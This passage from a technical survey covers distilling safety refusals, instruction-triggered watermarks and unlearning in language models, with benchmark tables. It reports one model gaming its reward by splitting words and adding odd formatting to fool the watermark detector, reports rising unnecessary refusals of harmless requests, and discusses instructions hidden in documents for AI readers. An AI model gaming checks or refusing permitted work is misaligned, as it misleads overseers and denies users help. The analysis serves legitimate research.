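SafeSteer clearly made the two Qwen models safer but had a negligible effect on Llama-3-8B. BFPO, which trains on a large set of human preferences, lowered Llama-3-8B's rate to 2.49%. Li and colleagues used a tenth of the Qwen learning rate for the Llama models, which may be why those models changed so little.

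The average for general ability does not show a small loss common to all four models. AlpacaEval also has a judge compare each answer with one from an older model, and the share of comparisons won fell by 0.9 to 2.0 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, a gain in school mathematics offset this fall. The loss was larger when the models sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Llama-3.2-3B's average then fell from 60.1% to 55.6%, and its score on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

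Li and colleagues measured directly whether the students refuse harmless requests, and the students absorbed very little of the teacher's behaviour. Refusals roughly doubled in the Qwen models, but only from 18 to 32 requests for Qwen3-4B and from 11 to 22 for Qwen2.5-7B. These counts are rough because they include any answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "not recommended". A more serious limitation is that AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests. An overly cautious student would first refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, and Li and colleagues did not test these.

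They also reduced the models' activations on 300 AlpacaEval requests to two dimensions and compared them. The student's activations overlapped almost entirely with the original model's, while the teacher's formed a separate cluster. But the teacher's shift is so large that it probably determines the two dimensions, and a smaller change in the student might not show up in them.

### What the restriction contributes

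Li and colleagues tested the restriction by training some students with a reverse KL over the whole vocabulary and others with a forward KL. The table shows the average of the MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) scores.

| Training loss | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | 59.3 | 53.3 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| Reverse KL, 50 tokens | 59.0 | 53.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
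| Reverse KL, whole vocabulary | 58.6 | 52.9 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| Forward KL | 58.2 | 49.5 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

The restriction preserved two to four points in the Llama models and less than one in the Qwen models. For these two variants, Li and colleagues reported neither attack success nor refusals of harmless requests. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the restriction protects mathematics and programming, but it does not show whether the restriction also keeps the student from refusing everything. The students might have stayed helpful without it, because they trained on only 100 requests, all harmful, and could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well.

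Li and colleagues attribute forward KL's poor results to its tendency to spread probability, while reverse KL settles on a single clear refusal. The arithmetic suggests another reason. If forward KL was also computed over only the 50 safety tokens, its loss was lowest when the student gave those tokens all of its probability, even at positions where the teacher gave them 10%. Reverse KL restricted to the same tokens is lowest when the student gives them less probability than the teacher does.

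Li and colleagues also tried rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to one in both models before computing the reverse KL. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell further, from 1.48% to 0.21%, but general ability fell from 69.2% to 66.1%. Llama-3.2-3B's score in school mathematics dropped from 72.0% to 48.7%. They say the optimizer inflates the safety tokens when the loss isn't tied to their actual probabilities. Rescaling also makes every position count equally. In the middle of a sentence where the safety tokens have a combined probability of 0.001, their relative odds affect the loss as much as they do when the model decides whether to refuse.

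### Choosing positions in the text

A developer can also keep the whole vocabulary and train at only some positions in each answer. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a teacher that is a copy of the student, given a prompt that encourages refusal. At each position in the student's answer, a program compares the two models' most probable tokens and looks the pair up in word lists that a language model compiled before training. It keeps the position if the teacher's token turns towards refusal ("But" where the student has "First") or starts to assess the request ("check" where the student has "make"), or if either model's token concerns harm ("illegal"). For Qwen3-1.7B, this left about 7 positions per answer, compared with 654 when training used every position.

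The choice of positions made a large difference. The EOPSA researchers compared three ways of choosing about 2% of positions to train on. The student answered 80.4% of harmful requests safely with random positions, 85.3% with the positions of highest KL divergence, and 90.0% with positions from the word lists. The listed positions accounted for only 7.3% of the total divergence between teacher and student, so most of what the prompt changed had little to do with safety. The size of the divergence is therefore a poor guide to what the student should learn, as it is with teachers that see a worked solution.

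The next table compares this method with training at every position and with Fu and colleagues' separate prompts for harmful and harmless requests. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmful requests answered safely. The second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model did not fully answer, in two tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

| Model | Original | Every position | Two prompts | Selected positions |
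|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4 / 0.2 | 83.5 / 6.8 | 88.7 / 10.6 | 91.2 / 6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 / 1.2 | 94.2 / 4.0 | 96.7 / 6.4 | 98.1 / 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.2 / 1.4 | 75.6 / 5.4 | 93.4 / 12.6 | 96.1 / 14.6 |

Selecting positions produced the safest students, and Liu and colleagues also report slightly better reasoning scores for EOPSA than for training at every position. But unnecessary refusals became more common in every trained model. In two of the three models, the student trained at selected positions refused more harmless requests than the one trained at every position. That makes sense, because the word lists determine where in an answer the student learns to refuse, and the loss is computed only on harmful requests, so it doesn't teach the student when to help.

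EOPSA also uses forward KL, which gave better results than reverse KL in its experiments, while SafeSteer found the opposite. The two results are compatible if SafeSteer's problem with forward KL comes from dropping most of the vocabulary. At each chosen position, EOPSA computes the divergence over 512 tokens that usually cover nearly all of the probability, so forward and reverse KL both have their minimum close to the teacher's distribution.

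### Limiting the change by request

Fu and colleagues' two prompts encourage the student to stay helpful, since half of the design concerns harmless requests. Their tests still found that training substantially increased refusals of such requests. Five models refused at most 0.5% of harmless requests from the WildJailbreak collection before training, and between 7.6% and 20.8% afterward. The worst case was Qwen3-1.7B, whose harmful answers had fallen from 49% to 4%.

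Changing the direction of the KL divergence shifted this balance slightly. With forward KL, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 11.8% of harmful requests and refused 10.3% of harmless ones. With reverse KL, the figures were 13.6% and 8.5%. With an equal mixture of the two, they were 15.4% and 6.4%. Fu and colleagues chose the mixture because users notice unnecessary refusals most.

Another option is to correct the teacher before training the student. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher whose prompt contains a list of safety principles. The developer first fine-tunes this teacher to give the original model's answers to ordinary requests, even with the principles in its prompt, and safer, rewritten answers to sensitive ones. This is meant to make the teacher's answers less curt and over-cautious, so that the student copies fewer faults.

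### A watermark on request

In the second case, the student learns a behaviour that it should show only when asked. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models to watermark their text when the prompt instructs them to. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a program can detect.

Normally only the company that runs a model can watermark its text, because the usual methods change the logits during generation. Outsiders can do it with an instruction to the model. For example, conference organisers can hide an instruction in a submitted paper, and if a reviewer has a chatbot write the review, the review will contain the watermark. The machine-learning conference ICML used a similar method in 2026 and identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

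Liu and colleagues used three kinds of instruction:

- *Token list*: use as many tokens as possible from a random fifth of the English vocabulary. For Qwen3 this means about 17,700 tokens, all listed in the prompt.
- *Initial letters*: favour words that begin with any of 13 given letters.
- *Acrostic*: begin successive sentences with the letters of a given 18-letter string.

For the first two, the detector counts how many distinct tokens in the answer fit the instruction. If n is the number of distinct tokens, X the number that fit and p₀ the share expected by chance, the score is

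z = (X − np₀) / √(np₀(1 − p₀))

An answer with 100 distinct tokens would contain about 20 from the token list by chance. If it contains 40, z is 5, which is very unlikely to be an accident.

Existing models followed these instructions poorly. Liu and colleagues tested 14, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary answers. For the token-list instruction, the detector caught at most 12% of any model's watermarked answers. Some models overdid the other instructions. Gemini 3 Pro's answers with preferred initial letters were always detectable, but their perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts a text, rose from 4.3 to 67.6.

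### The unaltered model as the target

The developer can produce the watermark by editing a copy's logits. The copy receives only the question, and a program adds 3 to the logit of every token that fits the instruction, which multiplies that token's odds against any token that doesn't fit by about 20. For the acrostic, the program does this only at the start of a sentence and only for tokens that begin with the current letter. It moves to the next letter after one success or three failures.

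The student sees the question and the instruction, and its own logits stay as they are. This reverses context distillation, where the teacher has the prompt and the student does not. With ℓ for the copy's logits, the target at each position is

q = softmax(ℓ + Δ)

where Δ contains the added numbers. The training data also include questions without an instruction. For these Δ is zero, so the target is simply the original model's prediction. The loss is the forward KL from q to the student's distribution p, summed over all positions. Because very unlikely tokens add little to the training signal, the program counts only the teacher's most probable tokens and rescales both distributions over them. Rescaling should do less damage here than in SafeSteer, because these tokens hold most of the teacher's probability at every position.

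Suppose the original model continues "The soup was too" with "hot" (0.70), "salty" (0.20) or "thin" (0.10), and the instruction favours words that begin with S. Adding 3 to the logit for "salty" changes the targets to 0.15, 0.83 and 0.02. The student has to learn these values when it sees the instruction and keep the original ones when it doesn't. At the start of training, the examples without an instruction have no effect, since the student already matches the original model. They start to have an effect as soon as the other examples change how the student answers without the instruction.

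For the three kinds of instruction, the training data contained 3,379, 1,865 and 2,906 watermarked answers, all written by the altered copy, and 1,000, 800 and 800 ordinary ones. Each watermarked example had its own list, letters or string, so the student had to learn to follow the instruction. If it only learned to favor the letter S, it would do badly on the next example. Snell and colleagues had achieved the same with their numbered tasks by training on every combination of number and text.

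*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), an earlier study, trained a student to match a watermarked teacher on ordinary text without any instruction. The resulting model watermarks everything it writes. There was no need to limit the change, because the goal was for the student to learn all of the teacher's behaviour.

### Results of the watermark training

The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-14B's watermarked answers that the detector recognised, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. Each test used a list, letters or string that had not appeared in training.

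| Training | Token list | Initial letters | Acrostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.6 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the copy's answers | 38.2 | 93.9 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 19.9 | 0.8 | 99.4 |
| Self-distillation | 82.2 | 92.5 | 84.9 |
| Self-distillation, then reinforcement learning | 94.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 |

In the paper's main result, the average rose from 10.0% to 97.4% over two stages of training. Self-distillation raised it to 86.5%, and reinforcement learning with the detector's score as the reward added the rest. Self-distillation also helped the second stage, because a model that almost never produces a watermark gets little useful reward. Reinforcement learning alone did well only on the acrostic, and there the model cheated by splitting words and adding odd formatting so that the right letters appeared where the detector treated the text as the start of a sentence.

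Ordinary fine-tuning used the altered copy's written answers but not its probabilities. It worked as well as self-distillation for initial letters, less than half as well for the token list, and not at all for the acrostic. Training on the full probability distributions helps most when any single word reveals little about the rule that produced it.

The watermark made the answers somewhat less natural. After self-distillation, perplexity rose from 3.0 to 4.9 with the token list and from 4.1 to 7.9 with the acrostic. The average grade given by a language model, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell only slightly, from 4.89 to 4.83 with the token list and from 4.82 to 4.63 with the acrostic. The student also followed reworded instructions and wrote detectable answers to medical and financial questions, although its training had included neither.

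Liu and colleagues did not report the quality of the student's answers without an instruction, which is the most important test for unintended change. They also did not train a student without the ordinary examples. The detector separated the student's instructed answers from its uninstructed ones almost perfectly, so the uninstructed answers must contain much less of the pattern, but they could have changed in other ways. The second stage could also have undone some of the protection, since it used only questions with an instruction.

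The method is most useful when a third party hides the instruction in a document without the user's knowledge. Training a model to follow such unusual instructions might also make it more willing to follow malicious ones hidden in a web page or an email. Liu and colleagues placed the instruction openly before the question and did not test how the training affects a model's willingness to follow hidden instructions.

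### Why an explicit instruction is easier to learn

The refusal and watermark experiments train the student to imitate the altered copy on some inputs and the original model on others. It can do both only if it can distinguish the two kinds of input. Under forward KL, a student that can't distinguish them minimizes its loss by averaging the two targets, weighted by how often each applies.

Suppose the altered copy refuses with probability 0.99 and the original model with probability 0.02, and that 30% of the training requests of a certain borderline kind are labeled "harmful". If the student cannot distinguish these from the rest, its best refusal rate for all of them is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 31%. Even perfect training on this data would therefore produce many unnecessary refusals. Watermarking hardly has this problem, because the watermark instruction is either in the prompt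 or not.

The side effects are consistent with this. SafeSteer's students refused few ordinary requests, while students in the other refusal experiments often failed on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The methods and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but it would be worth testing SafeSteer's students on such requests.

Restricting the loss to certain tokens or positions cannot solve this problem, because it does not teach the student which requests to refuse. It protects behaviour that the teacher's alteration would otherwise disturb unnecessarily. A developer could combine the two kinds of limit by adding harmless requests to SafeSteer, including ones that look dangerous, and using the original model's predictions over the whole vocabulary as the target. This would take one more pass through a model that the developer already has. Unlearning methods use a similar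 safeguard, the retain set, to preserve knowledge that the model should keep. The main work would be finding and labelling the borderline requests, because the original model's predictions protect behaviour only on the kinds of request that the training set includes.

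## Unlearning with flattened attention

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. An altered copy of the model can serve as the teacher if the alteration makes the copy forget that knowledge. One way to make it forget is to even out its attention weights.

### The unlearning problem

People want models to forget things for reasons of privacy, copyright and safety. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point to the EU's data protection law, which lets people demand the removal of their data, and to lawsuits over copyrighted training text. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that training a model to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge is not enough, because attackers find prompts that get around the refusal, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it. They also acknowledge that removing knowledge about cyberattacks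 can hurt defenders, since much of it is as useful to them as to attackers.

The *forget set* is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The ideal result is the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Retraining from scratch for every request would cost far too much, so developers fine-tune the existing model to try to approximate that result.

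*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes unlearning as requiring overfitting. The model should change its answers about one author without changing its answers about any other, although training normally generalises. The paper notes that unlearning some biographies can make a model answer questions about Barack Obama incorrectly.

### Why lowering probabilities can produce gibberish

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Where training raises the probability p of each correct next token, gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

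L = average of ln p over the tokens of the forget set

This loss has no minimum, because ln p falls without limit as p approaches zero. The gradient on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, so it grows as p falls, from 0.3 when p is 0.7 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest on the facts that the model has already forgotten, and each update also changes weights that the model needs for other text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the outcome catastrophic collapse. One of Maini and colleagues' unlearned models started a normal sentence about an author's career and then repeated the word "running".

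Zhang and colleagues' own method, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), puts a floor under the loss:

L = (2/β) · average of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to a whole answer, and β is a constant, usually 0.1. The gradient for each answer is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). This factor starts at 1 and drops to about 0.02 if every token in a 20-token answer becomes ten times less probable. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, the weights drift logarithmically with the number of steps when this factor is used, and linearly under gradient ascent.

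NPO still only trains the model away from certain text, while a teacher also supplies a replacement. Suppose the original model gives the first token of an author's name a probability of 0.95, and the teacher, a forgetful copy, gives it 0.05. The student starts as the original model, so the gradient on that token's logit is 0.90 at first and shrinks to zero as the student's probability falls to 0.05. The teacher's probabilities for other tokens determine which names the student learns to consider instead.

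### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks:

- *TOFU* contains 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.
- *MUSE* tests whether a model can forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It measures whether the model still recites the text, answers questions about it, or shows signs of having trained on it.
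- *WMDP* has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They approximate dangerous knowledge without containing the most sensitive parts.

TOFU uses fictitious authors, so a model fine-tuned on only the retained authors cannot contain any information about the others. That model gives researchers an exact standard of comparison, which they rarely have with real data.

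### A teacher with blurred attention

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, make the copy forget by dividing its attention scores by a temperature τ greater than 1. They do this in every head of every layer and leave the rest of the copy unchanged. Attention then becomes

Attention = softmax( QKᵀ / (τ√d) ) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors of all positions, and d is the length of a key vector. For a single position, if aᵢ is the ordinary score for position i, its weight is

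wᵢ = exp(aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/τ)

and the head outputs the average of the value vectors with these weights. Suppose the scores for three positions are 4, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Score 4 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary attention) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Infinite | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At temperature 1, the head attends almost entirely to the first position. At temperature 2, a quarter of its output comes from the other two, and at infinite temperature it averages all positions equally. The table holds the scores fixed, but in the copy each layer computes its scores from a residual stream that flattened attention in the layers below has already changed, so the changes build up.

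The student keeps ordinary attention. Its full loss is

L = λ · KL(p_τ ‖ p) on the forget set + retain loss

where p_τ is the copy's distribution and p the student's. The first term is a forward KL, averaged over every position in the forget set's own answers, so neither model writes any training text. The retain loss comes in two versions. One is ordinary cross-entropy on the correct answers in the retain set. The other is the forward KL from the original model to the student on the same answers. The second version gives the student two targets, as in the watermark training, and in TOFU the author's name usually shows which one applies.

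For TOFU, Zare Zade and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and went through the forget set five times. On other datasets, the best λ ranged from 0.001 for the Harry Potter books to 0.4 for news, so a developer can't reuse one value for all of them.

### Facts and grammar

Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU) depends on the claim that blurring attention harms factual recall more than grammar. A model has to combine a few specific words in the question to answer who was born in a certain city on a certain day, but it hardly needs to attend to earlier words to predict that "is" follows "The author".

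Zare Zade and colleagues tested this on TOFU. They had GPT-4o mark the words in each answer that state the requested fact, and they called the rest function tokens. They then fed each question and its correct answer to the copy at different temperatures and measured the probability it gave each token. As the temperature rose, both kinds of token became less probable, but the probability of the factual tokens fell much faster.

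Blurring a single layer had the clearest effect in layers 3 to 8, which fits earlier research that places much factual recall in a model's early layers. Blurring only layers 6, 7 and 8 of the teacher produced nearly as good a student as blurring every layer did.

The test supports the claim but leaves some doubt about the cause. GPT-4o marked only the words that answer the question, so the function tokens apparently include ordinary nouns and names as well as grammatical words. Zare Zade and colleagues also did not compare flattening attention with any other alteration, and other kinds of damage, such as random noise in the weights, might also make a model lose an invented author's name before it loses the word "is".

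They also prove that the copy forgets the facts and stays fluent within some range of temperatures. But the proof assumes that facts need sharply focused attention and function tokens don't, which is the claim in question. It also requires the temperature that removes every fact to be lower than the one at which fluency declines, and the assumptions don't guarantee that.

### Results on fictitious authors

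Zare Zade and colleagues report two main scores. *Model utility* combines six measures on the retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. *Forget efficacy* combines five measures on the forgotten authors, including how much the model's answer overlaps with the true one, the probability the model assigns to the true answer, and how varied its words are. Both scores are harmonic means, which are low if any component is low, so a model that repeats "running" gets a poor forgetting score even though it reveals nothing.

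The table shows results for forgetting 10% of the authors with Llama-2-7B. For methods with both kinds of retain loss, it gives the KL version. The third column is the per-token probability that the student still assigns to the true answers about forgotten authors. The last column is the overlap between its answers about retained authors and the correct answers. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Model utility | Forget efficacy | Probability of forgotten answers | Overlap, retained authors |
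|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.85 | 3.19 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 54.38 | 11.17 | 0.00 | 36.14 |
| NPO | 57.00 | 70.37 | 12.20 | 43.92 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 7.52 | 59.06 | 73.38 | 22.17 |
| The same, with answer preservation | 74.24 | 61.27 | 69.49 | 72.16 |
| Preferring "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.00 | 74.44 | 54.16 | 0.94 |
| Maximum entropy | 73.84 | 44.29 | 0.96 | 88.98 |
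| ASU | 73.27 | 78.16 | 13.17 | 68.42 |

ASU has the highest forgetting score, and its utility is only 2.58 points below the original model's. Two of the three methods that teach refusal ruin the model, because it learns to say "I'm not sure" to nearly everything, including the birth date of an author it should remember. Answer preservation prevents this by training the model to keep correct answers about retained authors more probable than refusals. But that model still gives the answers it was meant to forget a probability of 69% per token, so it has learned to withhold them without forgetting them.

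The comparison slightly favours ASU, since Zare Zade and colleagues searched for its best temperature but took the other methods' TOFU settings from earlier papers. ASU's lead in forgetting also depends on including fluency in the score. Maximum entropy, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every token in the vocabulary on the forget set, made the true answers far less probable than ASU did and did less harm to the model's knowledge of the retained authors. Its forgetting score is low mainly because its answers to the forgotten questions were repetitive.

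In practice, removal requests arrive one after another, so Zare Zade and colleagues also ran sequences of them. In the hardest sequence, they removed 10% of the authors at a time until they had removed 90%. The average of ASU's two scores stayed close to 75, compared with about 70 for maximum entropy and 45 for DPO, while gradient ascent failed immediately. But at each step they measured forgetting only on the authors they had just removed, so the experiment does not show whether the model still forgets the authors removed earlier.

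### What else the student loses

The small drop in utility understates how much the answers about retained authors worsened. Maini and colleagues reported that a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on all 200 authors gives answers that overlap 98% with the correct ones. After ASU, the overlap on retained authors was 68%, and a classifier judged that only 55% of the answers still implied the correct one. The utility score fell only slightly because it also covers real authors and world facts, where the student did well. When Zare Zade and colleagues removed only 1% of the authors, utility rose slightly, from 75.81 to 77.13, although overlap on the retained authors was down to 81%.

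Maini and colleagues had found the same pattern with one of the gradient methods. Accuracy fell most on the retained fictitious authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on facts about the world. A student is more likely to lose knowledge that is closer to the forgotten material.

A second experiment showed losses further away. Zare Zade and colleagues took Llama-3-8B, picked a small group of real people whom the model knew well, and trained it to forget them. Forget efficacy rose from 36.83 to 79.60 with the KL version, while utility, which they measured on similar people, fell from 61.38 to 55.76. On general tests, the model changed as follows:

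| Test | Original | ASU, KL | ASU, cross-entropy | "I don't know" with answer preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.84 | 62.90 | 63.42 | 62.04 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 56.57 | 51.19 | 49.32 | 53.41 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.51 | 68.84 | 63.91 | 73.24 |

Unlearning with flattened attention unintentionally made the model worse at school mathematics, and the method that teaches refusal did much less damage there. This may be because word problems require the model to look up particular numbers in the text, which a model with blurred attention does badly. The student may have learned some of this weakness along with the forgetting. The retain set consisted of questions about people, so it did little to protect arithmetic. Comparing how sharply the original model and the student attend to numbers would test this explanation, but Zare Zade and colleagues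 did not examine the student's attention.

### News, novels and hazardous knowledge

MUSE compares unlearned models with a retrained model, which TOFU's combined scores do not. In the table, the first column measures how well the model continues passages from the forget set word for word, and the next two measure how well it answers questions about each set. Privacy leakage reflects how easily an outsider can tell forgotten texts from similar texts that the model never saw. It is zero for the retrained model, negative if the model still gives the forgotten texts unusually high probability, and positive if it gives them unusually low probability.

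| Corpus and model | Recitation | Questions, forget set | Questions, retain set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 | −99.8 |
| News, retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 0.0 |
| News, NPO | 33.0 | 56.2 | 49.3 | −85.7 |
| News, ASU | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 59.6 |
| Books, original | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 | −57.3 |
| Books, retrained | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| Books, NPO | 54.4 | 36.7 | 61.4 | −54.6 |
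| Books, ASU | 5.3 | 28.6 | 62.5 | −51.0 |

The ASU student forgets more than a model trained with NPO on both corpora, and it keeps slightly more of what it should. On news, though, the student continues the articles worse than a model that has never read them, yet still answers questions about them much better than that model does. It seems to have unlearned the wording more thoroughly than the content.

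Its privacy results are poor. On news, the articles became so improbable that their low probability reveals that the model was trained on them. On the books, leakage barely changed. This student might satisfy a publisher who wants a model to stop reciting a novel, but it would not satisfy a patient who wants nobody to find out that a model trained on their records.

For WMDP, Zare Zade and colleagues trained the student to match the copy's residual stream at layer 7 instead of its predictions, and updated only the feed-forward blocks of layers 5 to 7. Blurring in later layers therefore has no effect on the target. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 32.1% on the biology questions and from 44.8% to 31.7% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. General knowledge fell by one point. On this task, the altered copy had no clear advantage over the random target used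 in RMU, a method by Li and colleagues that pushes activations towards a random direction. RMU lowered accuracy to 31.2% on biology and 28.2% on cybersecurity, and general knowledge fell by 1.5 points.

### Choosing the temperature

The temperature must be high enough for the copy to lose the facts but low enough for it to keep writing sentences. Zare Zade and colleagues start at 1 and double the temperature until the copy produces gibberish, which almost always happens above 4. They then narrow the range by measuring the probability the copy assigns to the true answers, and try several values within it. They chose 2.3 for all the TOFU tasks and values between 2.0 and 2.7 for MUSE and the real people.

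Small errors matter little. When Zare Zade and colleagues removed 5% of the authors with the KL version, they got these scores:

| Temperature | Model utility | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 73.88 | 75.91 |
| 2.4 | 72.34 | 79.83 |
| 2.8 | 71.31 | 81.37 |
| 3.0 | 71.20 | 75.71 |

Forgetting improves up to 2.8 and then worsens, probably because the teacher's text starts to break down and the student learns to imitate that too. The teacher writes nothing during training, so a developer has to let it answer some questions to notice the problem. The main result, at 2.3, had a utility of 74.18, higher than at 2.2 or 2.4, so differences of a point or two between methods may be noise.

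### Does a fluent wrong answer count as forgetting?

One TOFU question asks for the author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952, and the correct answer is Nikolai Abilov. The ASU student responds with an otherwise perfect sentence that names "the celebrated author Yevgeny Grinch", who does not exist even within TOFU's fiction.

If the aim is to resemble a model that never saw the data, this is a good answer. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that evaluations accept false answers because a model trained without the data also makes things up. The figures partly support this. The student's answers about forgotten authors overlapped 35% with the true ones, and Maini and colleagues measured 36% for a Llama-2-7B that had never read about the authors. However, an answer that repeats the question already shares many words with the correct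 one. The NPO students also answered with a "Yevgeny", so the name may simply be this model's default when it lacks the answer.

Another measure, the *truth ratio*, fits less well. It compares the probability of several false answers with that of the true answer in different words. Zare Zade and colleagues say that both should be about equally probable for a model without the knowledge, giving a ratio of about 1, but their forgetting score rewards ratios far from 1 in either direction. In the ASU student, the less likely kind of answer was on average about a fifth as probable as the other. Either many true answers are still more probable than the false ones, or the student has learned to avoid them. Either would distinguish it from a model that was never trained on them. Zare Zade and colleagues do not report TOFU's original test, which compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those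 of a model trained only on the retained authors.

A confident fabrication can be worse for users than a refusal. Someone who has asked a company to delete their data would not want its model to make up a new biography for them. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a dilemma that Tan and colleagues identified, in which aggressive unlearning makes the model less useful, while cautious unlearning leaves it making up new information to replace what was removed. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats honesty as a separate requirement and counts how often unlearned models admit that they don't know, with and without being instructed to.

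A developer can combine forgetting with refusal, at least for questions and answers. Zare Zade and colleagues combined ASU with refusal training and answer preservation, and on the 10% task the student reached a utility of 75.61 and a forget efficacy of 86.77, better than either method alone. The blurred teacher removes the fact, and the refusal training replaces it with an honest refusal. This doesn't carry over easily to news articles or novels, where the model continues a text and has no question to decline.

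### Robustness tests

Zare Zade and colleagues varied the temperature, the blurred layers, the retain loss and the number of removal requests. They also repeated the TOFU experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, where the 10% task gave similar scores of 71.81 for utility and 77.00 for forgetting.

Zare Zade and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge could be recovered by using adversarial prompts, storing the weights at lower precision, or training the student further, all of which can restore knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. Li and colleagues had at least attacked their own unlearned models with adversarial prompts and used simple classifiers to search the activations for the answers.

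The TOFU test is also easy because its questions about the forgotten authors use the same wording the student saw in training. Maini and colleagues warned that a method might change a model's answers only to particular wordings. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adds paraphrases to its TOFU evaluation. The same test on ASU's students would show whether they still name Nikolai Abilov when asked "Which writer comes from Astana?"

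## Unlearning with edited output scores

Flattening a copy's attention changes everything the copy computes afterwards, so a developer has little control over what it forgets. Editing the copy's logits is more direct, because the forget set shows which token comes next at every position and a program can lower that token's score. The difficulty is deciding what the student should predict instead.

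### Using a copy that has read the books again

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted Llama-2-7B to make the same predictions as a model that had never read the Harry Potter books. They point out that penalising the correct next word does not achieve this. In "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", it makes "Ron" less likely, but the model then predicts "Hermione" instead.

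A copy that hasn't read the books would be expensive to make, but a copy that has read them more often is cheap. Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them. This reinforced copy continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing before it mentions Harry Potter. If a token's logit is higher in the reinforced copy than in the original, the token probably has something to do with the books. With z for the original model's logits and z⁺ for the reinforced copy's, the target logits are

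z − α · max(0, z⁺ − z)

with α set to 5. If "magic" has a logit of 6 in the original and 8 in the reinforced copy, its target is −4. Tokens whose logits did not rise keep their scores.

The formula fails where the original model has already learned the books so well that more training hardly raises the logit. It also fails if the extra training moves "Hermione" ahead of "Ron", because the formula then lowers only "Hermione" and makes "Ron" more likely. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They took z from the original model's predictions on the translated text, and trained the student to make the edited predictions on the real text. The target at each position was only the highest-scoring token, not the full distribution.

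Fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The logit edit alone failed on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends, while the replacements alone reached the same familiarity score but did more damage to general abilities. The student still leaked knowledge of the books in a few cases, such as listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools.

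The prompts also made the forgetting look more complete than it was, because the student could still recognise answers it had mostly stopped producing. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) tested the published student on four-choice questions about Harry Potter. The student answered 58.6% correctly, compared with 66.4% for the original model and 25% for guessing.

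### Comparing an expert with a novice

Gandikota and colleagues' own method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), needs no reinforced copy. The frozen model reads each text in the forget set with no prefix, with a prefix that attributes it to an expert on the subject, and with one that attributes it to a novice. The target probability of each next token x is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · ( p(x | novice) / p(x | expert) )^η

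where η sets the strength. In terms of logits, this adds η times the difference between the novice's and the expert's scores. OGLS-SD uses the same kind of subtraction to strengthen reasoning.

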